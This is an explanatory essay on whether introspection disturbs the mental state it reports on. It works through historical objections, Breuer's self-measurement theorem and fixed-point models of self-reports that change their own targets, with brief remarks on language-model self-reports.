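# Whether introspection is broken or working as expected when the mind that reports is the mind reported on

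## What does it mean to say that introspection is working as expected?

Introspection is the way a person learns about her own mind without outside evidence such as a brain scan or a friend's observations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as the ability to access one's own mental life and contrasts it with perception, which connects a mind with the world around it. Someone who says that she is nervous, or that she would rather stay in tonight, is normally relying on introspection, and her statement is called a self-report. Psychologists, doctors and pollsters depend heavily on self-reports because they often have no other practical way to find out what a person feels or wants.

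Critics have long made two complaints about introspection. One is that looking inward disturbs whatever was there to see, as the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in 1830. The other is that people confabulate, which means they unknowingly make up answers about themselves and believe them. Critics usually combine these complaints, but the first could undermine the second. If looking inward changes the mind, a report that seems made up might accurately describe the mind after the change. Introspection would then be working as expected, and the critics' mistake would be comparing the report with the mind before the change.

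How much this argument can show depends on what introspection and confabulation are, and neither word has a settled definition.

### Introspection and its targets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) holds that a process is introspective only if it yields judgements about what is happening in the judge's own mind now or happened there a moment ago. A man may know that he was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but he cannot introspect that thought today. At most, he can introspect his present memory of it.

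Many philosophers add a detection condition, which requires the judgement to respond to a state that already exists and does not depend on the judgement for its existence. Suppose a woman says that she has a mental image of a pink elephant, and forms the image as she speaks. Her statement is true, but on this stricter usage she has not introspected, because she created the image instead of detecting one that was already there.

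The target of a self-report is the mental state, process or cause that the report is about. Feelings and attitudes are the usual targets, and causes are more doubtful ones. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose 1977 paper is still the standard reference for doubts about self-report, denied that people have access to the causes of what they do and think. But they allowed that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Not everyone agrees that people lack access to causes. *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, a philosophical paper on scepticism about introspection, describes a person who consciously reasons her way to a belief. She seems to know that reasoning produced it, and to know this in a way that nobody else could.

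### Confabulation

German neurologists of the early 1900s first used "confabulation" as a technical term, for patients with a severe amnesia now known as Korsakoff's syndrome. In this original sense, a confabulation is a false report of a memory. The philosopher William Hirstein gives the example of an office worker, retired for twenty years, who says that he spent yesterday at the office doing the year-end inventory. Over the century researchers extended the term to paralysed patients who deny that they are paralysed, blind patients who insist that they can see, and eventually healthy people who give mistaken reasons for their own actions.

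In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on confabulation, Hirstein (2009) admits that confabulation has no orthodox definition and argues that a definition should not depend on falsity. A Korsakoff's patient who has named the wrong day of the week four times in a row might say on the fifth attempt that it is Tuesday and be right, but he still made the answer up. Hirstein therefore proposes that a person confabulates when she claims something, believes it and is confident of it, but her thought is ill-grounded and she does not know that it is, though she should.

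The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people learn what they believe and want by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. Fiala and Nichols (2009), who dispute this view in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, ask what "confabulation" could mean on such a theory. It could cover every self-attribution that comes from interpretation, only the false ones, or some narrower group of the false ones. They take Carruthers to mean the false ones, because on the widest reading a person who carefully works out from the evidence what she must have been thinking last week would, oddly, be confabulating even if she got it right. They also note that people in several famous experiments began their explanations with something like "I don't really know". Some textbook cases would therefore not count as confabulation under Hirstein's requirement of confidence.

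Most of these usages involve a sincere self-report that the speaker made up without realizing it and without access to the fact it states. Such a confabulation is usually false but can be true by luck.

### The argument in five steps

1. The process that reports on a mind and the process it reports on run on the same physical system. They have a shared substrate.
2. So reporting changes the target.
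3. The report describes the changed target correctly.
4. What people call confabulation is this kind of report.
5. So introspection is not broken.

The list is a reconstruction, since the whole argument seems to have no standard statement. Various writers have proposed parts of it, though most of them would not accept its conclusion.

*The Monitoring System Is the Failing System*, an informal post by @museical.bsky.social, states the premise about a shared substrate almost word for word. The account presents itself as an AI companion called Lumen, and the post is weak evidence about any mind, human or artificial. It is interesting mainly because it draws the opposite conclusion from the premise, arguing that a check for a fault is worth little if the mechanism doing the checking is the one that has the fault. A shared substrate alone evidently does not support optimism about introspection.

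The claim that reporting changes the target has more substantial support from two philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Christopher Hill thinks that introspective attention can amplify, enrich or even create an experience. Jesse Prinz agrees that introspection often intensifies or otherwise modifies its target, and he concludes that in such cases it gives "access" only in a weakened sense. His conclusion is less optimistic than that of the five steps.

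Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, come nearest to the claim that the report is right about the changed target. Critics say that introspection distorts experience. Bitbol and Petitmengin reply that showing this would require comparing the report with the experience as it was before anyone observed it, which nobody can get at without observing it. They trace this reply to the philosopher Edmund Husserl. They credit Benny Shanon, writing in 1984, with the solution that introspection bears directly on the experience as reflected upon, and that only the critics insist on measuring it against something earlier. Still, they prefer to judge a report by how well it coheres with itself, with other people's reports and with measurements of the brain, and they do not say that it *matches* the reflected experience. They also have not entirely given up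 on the earlier experience, since they credit their own interview method with bringing later reports closer to the experience of an initial choice. It is hard to see what "closer" means if there is nothing to compare a report with.

In *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) describe the mainstream view that a person who confabulates misrepresents the state of her mind at some relevant point *before* she answered. They question whether this account is complete, because saying what one thinks or wants also helps to regulate what one does next. The philosopher Victoria McGeer compares the speaker to a driver, who knows where the car is going in a way that a passenger does not, because the driver can make it go there. This weakens the case for judging a self-report only against the earlier state. But steering one's future conduct differs from describing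 one's present state, and the third step needs the description.

The conclusion has its own partial precedent in an undated podcast transcript, NMF meets Neuroscience's *Why Introspection Confabulates*. One of the speakers, Toye Oyelese, says that introspection's tendency to misdescribe is the "expected behaviour" of a process that builds a representation instead of reading one off. The source is casual, and it is useful mainly because it shows that "expected" is ambiguous. A cheap watch that loses five minutes a day is behaving as expected to anyone who knows the mechanism, but it still shows the wrong time. Oyelese means "expected" in roughly that sense. The argument in five steps needs a stronger sense, in which the reports are *right* about something. It also needs more than first-person authority, the special standing of a person's word about her own mind, which De Bruin and Strijbos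 treat as separate from whether she represents her mind correctly.

The psychologist Nick Chater accepts much of this picture but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, he argues that people have no stable store of beliefs and desires to inspect, and that the mind improvises them when somebody asks. In his view, the question does not alter a prior belief, because there was none, and he concludes that introspection is an illusion. A defender of the five steps could reply that a belief formed a second ago is still a belief, and that a person can report it accurately. So part of the disagreement is over whether a state that the question produced is a proper object of introspection.

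### Nervousness, and then coffee

A woman is waiting for a job interview. Her nervousness is 3 on a scale of 10, but she is reading a magazine and not thinking about how she feels. A friend asks how nervous she is. The question turns her attention to her stomach and the interview, so her nervousness rises to 5, and she answers "5".

The 3 is the prior state, meaning the target as it was before anyone asked about it or attended to it. The 5 is the altered state, meaning the target after the asking and attending have changed it. Her report is wrong about the prior state by two points but right about the altered state. Nobody in the waiting room has an instrument that could have measured the 3, so the example stipulates it. Bitbol and Petitmengin would object here.

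Whether "5" is a good answer depends partly on what the friend wanted to know. If he wanted to know how she is feeling now, she has told him. If he is a doctor who wants to know how nervous she is on an ordinary morning, when nobody is asking, her answer misleads him even if she faithfully reported what she found.

Timing also matters in this example. The question changed the woman's feeling before she spoke, so there was a 5 for her to find when she answered. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* takes up a contrasting case from Hill that philosophers attribute to Rogers Albritton. Some students initiating a newcomer into their fraternity show him a razor, blindfold him, tell him that they will draw it across his throat, and then touch him with an icicle. For a split second he believes that he is in pain. Even if that belief caused a real pain, the paper replies, there would be a time lag, so for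 some moment, however short, he believed that he was in pain when he was not yet in pain. The woman in the waiting room does not have this problem because her judgement came after the change. The phrase "reporting changes the target" therefore conflates several events, such as hearing the question, attending to the feeling and putting it into words, and it matters which of them causes the change.

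Suppose she adds, "It's because of the coffee." This claim has a different kind of target, a past cause, which the friend's question cannot change. If the café gave her decaf by mistake, caffeine did not make her nervous, however the question has affected her since. Blaming the coffee may calm her down or lead her to order tea tomorrow, but neither effect would make it true that coffee produced the 3. If anything, the question has made her explanation worse, because two of the five points now come from the question and she has left that out.

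The difference matters because, in the best-known experiments on confabulation, researchers asked people to explain their choice of stockings or of a face, and the reasons for a choice seem closer to the coffee example than to the example of the 5.

The force of the fourth step also depends on its definition of confabulation. If the word covers every self-interpretation, then some confabulations are certainly accurate, but no critic of introspection had to deny that. If it covers only false self-interpretations, then a report that is true of its target was never a confabulation, and the fourth step amounts to the claim that the researchers wrongly marked "5" as false because they checked it against the 3. Hirstein's definition poses a bigger problem for the argument, because under it even a true report can be a confabulation. Suppose the woman says "5" whenever anyone asks her for a number,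 whatever she feels. This time she happens to be right, as the amnesic patient was about Tuesday. To show that she isn't confabulating, a defender has to show that her answer depended on her nervousness, so that if her nervousness had been at 7, she would have said "7". That dependence of a report on its target is its grounding.

The steps need different kinds of evidence. Moving from the first to the second requires a reason to think that a shared substrate must cause any disturbance at all, and experiments can then show how much being asked changes what people feel, think and choose. The third step raises a logical question, whether a report can be true of a state that it changes, and an empirical one, whether the reports of language models (the systems behind chatbots) match their state before the question or after it. Researchers can measure the internal activity of these models. The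 evidence on the fourth step comes from the classic cases of human confabulation and from cases where language models describe themselves wrongly. The conclusion also needs a reason to count a report that makes itself true as self-knowledge, and a way to tell a report that disturbs its target from one that is merely faulty.

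## Does a shared substrate force the observer to disturb what it observes?

People who say that introspection must disturb the mind often cite Comte, but in 1830 he made the stronger claim that introspection is impossible. In the passage that Bitbol and Petitmengin quote, he says that a thinker "cannot split himself in two parts", one to reason and the other to watch the reasoning. His reason is that the observing organ and the observed organ are identical. An observer must at least make contact with a thing to disturb it, and on Comte's view there is no separate observer to make that contact.

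Socrates had already raised a similar doubt in Plato's *Charmides*, where he dismisses the idea of a kind of vision that sees no colour, only itself and other visions. The complaint about disturbance has a separate history. David Hume wrote in 1739 that reflecting on his own mind would disturb its natural workings too much for him to draw any sound conclusion.

The five-step argument works only if Hume is right and Comte is wrong. If self-observation were impossible, as Comte claimed, nobody could report on the altered state either.

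### What the early replies concede

John Stuart Mill answered Comte in 1865 that a person need not watch a mental act while performing it, because she can examine it in memory a moment later. William James took up this answer in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

This deals with Comte's worry, since the thinker never has to do two things at once. The observation also cannot disturb its target, because nothing that happens at noon can change what somebody felt a minute earlier. If the friend in the waiting room had asked, "How nervous were you just before I spoke?", the woman's nervousness could have jumped to 5 and "3" would still have been the right answer.

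Mill and James concede to Comte that we can't observe an experience as it happens. Observing it afterward leaves the experience undisturbed but adds a new source of error, because memory can be wrong. Bitbol and Petitmengin mention two ways this can happen, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett named after political methods of falsifying history. In the "Orwellian" way, a person reaches one conclusion about her experience and later rewrites her memory of having reached it. In the "Stalinesque" way, she reaches no conclusion at the time and puts the whole story together once all the evidence is in.

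The delay between a mental state and the judgement about it can be short, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a short delay is natural anyway if introspection works by detecting the state. Some psychologists rely on such a delay in a method called descriptive experience sampling, in which a beeper goes off at random moments and people report what was in their minds a few seconds before the beep. They cannot know when it will sound, so they have little chance to prepare an experience for inspection.

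In 1874, Franz Brentano conceded that inner *observation*, turning one's full attention on a mental event, makes the event disappear. But he thought psychology could rely on inner *perception*, in which a person attends to something else and notices the mental event in passing. Bitbol and Petitmengin compare this to an astronomer who is watching a planet and notices that the telescope is vibrating.

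But nobody can produce inner perception on request. As soon as the friend asks the woman about her nerves, the woman attends to them, and she is observing in the sense Brentano ruled out. She could perhaps have noticed her nerves in passing while she read the magazine, and then recalled what she had noticed, but that explanation combines Brentano's reply with Mill's and has the problems of memory as well.

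The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another problem. Psychologists who defended introspection as a passive registering of mental contents came to picture consciousness as a field, with some contents at the focus of attention and others at the fringes. Their method then presupposed a theory of what it was meant to investigate, as if people had to accept a particular theory of heat to measure temperature.

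Edward Titchener, who led the American school of introspective psychology, wrote that a person who tries to report changes in consciousness as they happen interferes with them. He also wrote, seemingly in contradiction, that trained observers could take mental and even written notes without interfering. Training might explain the difference, but to show that it does, he would have needed a way to measure the process in people who were not observing it.

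Wilhelm Wundt tried to limit the disturbance by keeping the task simple. Attention has little to disturb in a process such as seeing a red lamp, and the experimenter can repeat it as often as needed. Wundt mostly asked observers to judge how long a stimulus lasted, how strong it was, how many stimuli there were, or whether two occurred at the same time. According to Bitbol and Petitmengin, the answers matched the stimuli reasonably well.

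That result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover most of what people want to learn from introspection, such as their motives, moods and reasoning. Being right about a lamp is also different from being right about one's experience of it. A person might correctly say that the lamp is red while her close attention makes the red look more vivid than it otherwise would. Wundt's results show that a report can stay accurate despite observation, but they are weaker evidence that observation leaves the experience unchanged.

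More recent work on what psychologists call quantified introspection gets closer to the mind itself. Participants do a simple task and then estimate how long they spent on it. They are reporting on their own performance, and the experimenter can check their estimates against a clock, which doesn't depend on introspection. The estimates are fairly accurate, at least for simple tasks.

### Attention as a volume control

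None of these replies applies to full attention to a complicated feeling while the feeling lasts. On the views of Hill and Prinz, such attention often changes the feeling. Hill's claim that attention can amplify or even create a sensation is easy to try out. Most people wearing a watch don't feel the strap until someone mentions it.

It is hard to say which of Hill's two effects this is. Bitbol and Petitmengin distinguish two views of consciousness. On the "abundant" view, people experience most of their mental processes without attending to them, so the wearer had a faint sensation of the strap all along and attention strengthened it. On the "scarce" view, most of those processes are unconscious, so there was no sensation until attention produced it. Asking the wearer won't show which view is right, because the question draws their attention to the strap.

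Prinz thinks this weakens a person's access to her own mind, but how far it does so depends on what she wants to find out. Somebody who turns up a quiet radio can learn which song is playing but can no longer hear how quiet it was. Similarly, the woman in the waiting room may learn that she is nervous and not just hungry, even if attending to the feeling keeps her from accurately judging how strong it was before.

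But these effects come from how attention happens to work in human brains, not from the fact that she is observing herself. Observation can also disturb things when the observer and the observed are separate. A doctor who presses on a sore stomach to find out where it hurts makes it hurt more, and a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea. Disturbance therefore does not require a shared substrate, but a shared substrate might still be enough to produce it.

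### Same parts, same resource or same medium

Comte's word "organ" covers three different situations.

In one of them, the two processes use the same parts. A man is silently repeating a telephone number. If he silently says "I am repeating a telephone number", he has to stop repeating it, because he has only one inner voice. The report disturbs its target here only because it has to change what the inner voice is doing. Two processes can share a part without disturbance if neither has to change it, as two clerks can consult the same page of a ledger.

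In another, the processes have separate parts but *compete for one resource*, such as attention, time or short-term memory. People who explain each step aloud while doing mental arithmetic may slow down. Whether and how much they do depends on their spare capacity. Someone strolling through a park can usually describe her walk without walking any worse.

The last possibility is that the observer and what it observes share *only a medium*. Two diary entries may be in the same notebook, but writing on page 40 doesn't change page 12. Similarly, a person's nervousness and her judgement about it are both activity in one brain, but that alone doesn't imply that one interferes with the other.

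The first step of the argument establishes only the last kind of sharing. To show that reporting disturbs the target, a defender also needs evidence that the reporting process has to alter the target's parts, or that it takes a resource the target needs.

The evidence about brains is mixed. Bitbol and Petitmengin cite neurophysiological results as consistent with the idea that introspecting is a modified form of the original mental process, with no separate monitor, which would mean that the same parts do both. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that researchers have traced people's ability to judge their own decisions to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain. Vision depends mainly on areas at the back, so a person who judges how well she saw something is probably relying partly on different tissue than she used to see it. These areas are connected,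 so they could still interfere with each other, but Comte cannot simply assume that the observing organ is the observed one.

A physicist might object that no two things in the same world are fully independent. Svozil (2016) argues in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* that an observer inside the world must interact with an object to inspect it, and that the interaction changes both. This is hard to avoid in quantum mechanics because physical systems exchange energy in discrete amounts.

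Even if Svozil is right, his point applies to every observation, including the friend's glance at the woman's face, so it gives no special reason to worry about introspection. It also doesn't establish how large the change is or which property changes. For example, light from a policeman's torch pushes a parked car very slightly but doesn't change its number plate.

The idea that reporting must change something is still partly true. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) presents a general model of observation in which the observer has to end up in one state if the answer is yes and another if it is no. The model doesn't specify what happens to the thing observed. If the observer is part of a larger system, arriving at a report usually changes that system, because the part that reports has changed. But the second step of the argument requires a change in the target,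 not just in the part that reports.

### A program that times itself

Suppose a function in a computer program takes 10 milliseconds (ms) to run. A programmer records this by adding code that reads the clock when the function starts and again when it finishes, then writes the difference to a log. Writing to the log takes 2 ms. The program has only one processor, which can't run the function and write the log at the same time, so the whole job takes 12 ms with logging.

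The log correctly records 10 ms. The program read the clock at 0 ms and at 10 ms, and the extra 2 ms came after the second reading. (Reading the clock also takes time, but well under a thousandth of a millisecond on an ordinary computer.) So although the function and the logger compete for the same processor, the report accurately gives the time the function would have taken without the logger.

Suppose the programmer also wants the program to write a progress note to the log when the function is halfway through. The note takes 2 ms, so the function finishes at 12 ms and the final entry is 12. That entry is correct for this run but wrong for a run without the note. The woman's answer of "5" in the waiting room is similar, because the question changed her nervousness before she took the reading. Both versions of the program run on the same hardware, but in this one the disturbance comes before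 the second clock reading instead of after it.

Logging can still slow the program later. If the program calls the original function a hundred times, logging adds 200 ms in total. Writing the log might also push some of the function's data out of the processor's fast memory, so that the next call takes 10.3 ms. But the log entry for that call will be 10.3 ms, which is again correct.

The log leaves out the 2 ms the program spent writing it. To include them, the program would have to write "12" before the 12 ms were over, so the entry would partly be a prediction of how long it would take to write.

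Minds can work like the first version only if they record their state before the disturbance starts. Mill and James in effect say that memory does this. Language models resemble the program more closely than people do, because they keep a fixed record of their activity on earlier words.

### Breuer's theorem

Thomas Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or partly by chance. The result looks at first like a mathematical version of Comte's objection.

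The physicist S. N. Mayburov summarizes the reasoning in two papers on quantum measurement. Let *s* be the state of the whole system. In the classical case it consists of the observer's own state, *o*, and the state of everything else, *r*. Whatever the observer has found out must show up somewhere in *o*, because the observer has nowhere else to keep a record. Now take two states of the whole system that agree about the observer and differ elsewhere:

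*s*₁ = (*o*, *r*₁) and *s*₂ = (*o*, *r*₂).

If two states of the whole system leave the observer with the same record, the observer cannot tell which of them is the actual one. The proof then only needs to show that such a pair exists. Mayburov (2008) remarks in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse* that this is obvious in the classical case, because the observer has fewer independent ways to vary than the whole system.

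Quantum systems complicate this because two of them can be correlated in ways that separate descriptions of each leave out. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, explains that Breuer obtained the observer's state by averaging over everything outside the observer. This averaging can erase the difference between two states of the whole system that differ only in how the observer is correlated with its surroundings. Breuer therefore concludes that an observer cannot measure certain quantum correlations between itself and an outside system.

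A machine with three on/off switches shows how much the theorem leaves open. Switches A and B make up the observer, and switch C is the rest of the machine. The machine has eight states and the observer has only four, so the observer cannot have a different record for each state of the machine.

Suppose, however, that the machine's wiring makes A copy C. As long as the wiring works, A is an accurate report on C. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the observer needs only two different records to show whether C is on or off, and it has four. The observer loses A's previous setting, which the copy overwrites, but C doesn't change.

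Breuer's theorem therefore does not support the claim that self-observation disturbs its target. The limit comes from how much the observer can record, and it would apply even if measurement disturbed nothing. "Accurate" in Breuer's title means able to tell every state apart, a much stricter standard than people apply when someone says she is nervous.

A classic experiment gives a human parallel, though the limit on what people could report has a different cause. In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people sixteen letters arranged in four rows. They could report only about four letters from the whole display, but when he asked for a single row, they could report three or four letters from it, whichever row he chose. His choice of row could hardly have put the right letters into their memories.

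The theorem may not apply to introspection. Breuer equates a statement about a system with the set of physical states in which the statement is true. Hansen and Wolf (2018), in *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem*, question whether anyone can translate a person's account of her own experience into physics in this way. If they are right, "I'm nervous" may not pick out any definite set of brain states, and the proof would not cover it. But this objection cannot help Comte, because it removes a limit on self-reports without adding one.

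Aerts argues that an observer cannot completely know even its own state, a possibility that Breuer's proof might seem to leave open because it also requires something outside the observer. He uses a diagonal argument, which constructs a case that any supposedly complete list must leave out, to show that an observer has some yes-or-no properties that it cannot observe perfectly. By perfect observation he means getting the right answer whatever state the thing is in. He points out that an indicator stuck on "yes" might be right about half the time without observing anything. The woman who says "5" whenever anyone asks her for a number has the same problem. Like Breuer's theorem, the result is about some properties and leaves room for perfect observation of others.

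The theorem does limit an observer's ability to check its own reliability. If the wiring in the three-switch machine breaks, A may be on while C is off. The observer can't distinguish this from the working state in which both are on, because A and B have the same settings in each. So A could be right about C for years, and the observer still couldn't confirm from its current record alone that the wiring works. An engineer who can see both A and C could check by comparing them.

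## Can a report be true of a state that the report changes?

The friend's question raised the nervousness of the woman in the waiting room from 3 to 5 before she answered, so she only had to report the 5. Suppose instead that saying a number calms her, so that the number is out of date by the time her friend has taken it in. Could she have picked a number that would still be right afterward?

Let *r* be her report, this time on a scale from 0 to 9, and let *f*(*r*) be her nervousness after she makes it. Her report is true of the altered state when *f*(*r*) = *r*. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point of *f*, because *f* leaves it unchanged. Whether one exists depends on how her nervousness responds to each report she might make.

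### Predictions that affect what they predict

Economists faced this problem long before anyone applied it to introspection. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast an economy with statistics and economic theory alone, because a forecast from a respected source changes what people do and therefore the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later work on the problem, trace the mathematical reply to Morgenstern back to two 1954 papers, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, which dealt with prices, and one by Herbert Simon on elections.

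Both papers concern public predictions, which, unlike private ones, reach the people they are about and can affect what those people do. If suppliers hear a forecast of next season's price, they may change how much they produce, which changes the price. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes the model as *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the published prediction and *p* is the price that follows. The prediction is correct if *R*(*P*) = *P*. The 1954 papers proved that such a *P* exists if *R* is continuous (has no jumps) and the quantities involved stay within fixed limits.

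Simon was interested in forecasts that help the leading candidate, because voters like to back a winner, and in forecasts that help the underdog. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a formula that fits the underdog effect. Let *p* be a candidate's chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, and let *q* be the published forecast. The chance after publication is

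4(*q* − 0.5)² × 0.5 + [1 − 4(*q* − 0.5)²] × *p*.

Suppose an election forecast of 50% has no effect on the race, while a forecast near 0 or 100% pulls it toward a tie, perhaps because the favourite's supporters stay at home. If a candidate would otherwise have a 90% chance of winning, publishing a forecast of 90% lowers that chance to about 64%, so the forecast is wrong. A published forecast of 77.7% would be correct, because it would lower the chance to 77.7%.

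On the 0 to 9 scale, such a number must exist. Let *g*(*r*) = *f*(*r*) − *r*, the amount by which the woman's nervousness ends up above her report. If she reports 0, her nervousness cannot end up below 0, so *g*(0) is zero or more. If she reports 9, it cannot end up above 9, so *g*(9) is zero or less. Because *g* goes from zero or more to zero or less without jumping, it must equal zero for some report *r*, and for that report *f*(*r*) = *r*.

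This is the intermediate value theorem from school calculus. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate it with a square and its diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal if it stays inside the square. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, on which the 1954 papers relied, extends the result to several quantities at once. It would cover a woman who rates her nervousness, tiredness and hunger at the same time, even if each rating affected all three feelings.

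Whether a report can be true can depend on the scale's limits as well as on continuity. If a man always ends up one point more nervous than he says he is, he can never report truly on an endless scale. On a scale that stops at 9, he can say "9" and be right, but only because the scale goes no higher.

Continuity and fixed limits are enough to guarantee that a true report exists, but one can exist without them. If a person's state goes to 2 whenever she reports less than 5, and to 8 otherwise, her response jumps at 5, but reports of "2" and "8" would both be true.

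### Worked cases on a scale of 0 to 9

Suppose that the woman's nervousness is 6 before she speaks, and that every point she admits to takes half a point off:

*f*(*r*) = 6 − 0.5*r*.

For her report to be true, *r* has to equal 6 − 0.5*r*, so 1.5*r* = 6 and *r* = 4. If she says "4", she loses two points and ends up at 4.

She can reach 4 without algebra by repeatedly correcting her report. If she starts with "6", which is how she felt before speaking, the report takes three points off and leaves her at 3. If she corrects it to "3", she loses only a point and a half, which leaves her at 4.5. Further corrections take her to 3.75, 4.125 and 3.9375, and each one halves her distance from 4.

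Now suppose that she gets more relief from talking, and every point she admits to takes off a point and a half, down to a minimum of 0:

*f*(*r*) = 6 − 1.5*r*, or 0 if that is negative.

The true report is 2.4, because saying "2.4" takes off 3.6 points and leaves 2.4. But correcting herself no longer helps her find it. If she says "6", she drops to 0. If she then says "0", she gets no relief and is back at 6, and this can repeat forever. Starting close to 2.4 doesn't help either, because each correction leaves her one and a half times as far from it as before. From 2.5 she goes to 2.25, 2.625, 2.06 and 2.91.

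The two cases differ in the strength of the effect. By a theorem of Stefan Banach, if a change in the report always produces a change in the state that is smaller by at least some fixed proportion, there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated correction converges on it. Half a point of relief per point reported meets this condition, but a point and a half does not. The stronger case still has only one true report, because her state falls as her report rises, but she needs a better way to find it. She could move her report only halfway toward her new state each time, which would take her from 6 to 3, 2.25, 2.44 and 2.39.

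Engineers meet the same difficulty when they retrain a predictive model on new data that the old model's predictions have influenced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that retraining converges if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ describes the curvature of the error measure, and β describes how sharply that measure reacts to the data. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never converge.

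In some cases there is nothing to find. Suppose that her friend goes back to his phone if she reports anything below 5, which leaves her to worry, but reassures her if she reports 5 or more:

*f*(*r*) = 7 if *r* is below 5, and 3 otherwise.

If she says "3", she ends up at 7, and if she says "7", she ends up at 3. No number, whole or decimal, matches how she feels after she says it. She may know exactly how she feels at every moment and still be unable to give him a true number, because saying it changes how she feels by too much.

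Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply here because her nervousness jumps at a report of 5. It would apply if the reassurance came in gradually, so that her nervousness fell in a straight line from 7 to 3 as her report went from 4.9 to 5.1. Then "5" would be true, but she would have to be very precise to report it. "4.9" would leave her at 7 and "5.1" would leave her at 3, so a slip of a tenth of a point would make her report wrong by 2.1.

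Finally, suppose that she is completely suggestible and becomes exactly as nervous as she says she is:

*f*(*r*) = *r*.

Now every report is true, and she never has a reason to correct herself, because whatever she says she feels, she then finds that she feels it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a model that has reached a stable point to a person in an echo chamber, because the data it has helped to produce never count against it.

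### Finding the true report

Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a correct public prediction can exist, but a forecaster might never find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know *R*, including how much the suppliers will believe her. If they believe her only half the time, the price responds differently and the correct prediction is a different number.

Later economists questioned whether a correct public prediction exists in realistic cases. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Jordan found that in an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), Richard Henshel wrote in 1995 that people's reactions to predictions are rarely continuous, so the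 1954 result rarely applies.

Self-reports raise the same worry, because people usually rate their feelings in whole numbers and the theorem needs a continuous range of possible reports. The woman who gets a point and a half of relief for each point she reports could say "2", which leaves her at 3, or "3", which leaves her at 1.5, so neither report is true. "2.4" would be true, but it would be odd to say to a friend. Vaguer words might serve her better. If saying "a little nervous" calms her as much as "2.4" would have, she ends up at 2.4, which most people would count as a little nervous.

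The calculations also assume that each new report replaces the effect of the last one, so that she always starts again from 6. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar assumption and call it statelessness. It suits a price forecast that the forecaster can withdraw and replace, but feelings may not reset this way. If the relief lasts, and each report lowers her remaining nervousness by half the number she reports, then repeated reports will take her from 6 to 3, 1.5, 0.75 and eventually almost nothing. The report that stays true is then "0" rather than "4".

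Another difference is that a forecaster can work out her answer before anyone hears it, while a person describing herself may change how she feels just by silently trying out answers. Her rough work could therefore have the same effect as her final report.

### True of the altered state, informative about the prior one

Suppose the woman gets half a point of relief for each point of nervousness she admits to, finds the true report, and tells her friend "4". He can work out how nervous she was before she spoke if he knows how strongly talking affects her. Let *s* be her prior state and *k* the points of relief she gets for each point she admits to. Then her state after reporting *r* is *f*(*r*) = *s* − *kr*, and the true report, where *f*(*r*) = *r*, is *s*/(1 + *k*). Her friend recovers the prior state by multiplying her report by 1 + *k*. Here *k* is 0.5, so he multiplies 4 by 1.5 and gets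 6. The same rule works if she starts at 7.5, in which case the true report is 5.

If he doesn't know *k*, he learns less. If he knows only that *k* lies between 0.25 and 1, he can conclude from "4" that she started between 5 and 8. If he assumes that talking has no effect, he will conclude that she started at 4 and be wrong by two points, even though she told the truth.

For the completely suggestible woman, *f*(*r*) = *r*, so her prior state doesn't appear in the formula. Her report of "4" is true whether she was at 1 or at 8 before she said it. Her friend could still learn about her prior state if he knew how she chose the number, for example if she always picks the one that matches what she felt a moment earlier. But he would be relying on that habit, and the truth of her report would give him no further information about her prior state.

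A report can also be accurate about the past but false about the present. The woman who started at 6 and said "6" was right about her state before she spoke but three points off about her state afterward.

So a report can be true of the altered state without being informative about the prior state, or the reverse. Strong suggestibility is not the only way to lose the information. If speaking up always brought a person to 5, wherever she started, the woman who says "5" whenever anyone asks her for a number would be right every time, but her answer would reveal nothing about how she had felt before.

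Most people are presumably only partly suggestible. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* has a second formula, for predictions that pull the outcome toward themselves, and in the notation used here it becomes

*f*(*r*) = α*r* + (1 − α)*s*,

where α is the strength of the pull. At α = 0 the report has no effect, and at α = 1 every report is true. For any value in between, setting *f*(*r*) = *r* gives *r* = *s*. The only report that is exactly true of the altered state is the one that was already true of the prior state. This is good news for a defender of introspection, because a partly suggestible person who gets her present state exactly right has got her earlier state right too.

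But self-reports are rarely exact, and a near miss is much less informative. Suppose that α is 0.9 and she starts at 6. If she says "2", she ends up at 2.4. Her report is 4 points away from her prior state but only 0.4 away from her altered state, so it would count as correct after rounding to whole numbers.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a predictor can do well: *learning*, which means fitting the world as it already is, and *steering*, which means pushing the world toward the prediction. Their example is a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently for that reason, and so makes her more likely to watch it. In the example of the woman who says "2", steering removed 3.6 points of error and learning removed none. Somebody who checks a report only against the state it has changed can't distinguish a person who knows herself well from one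 who is merely suggestible.

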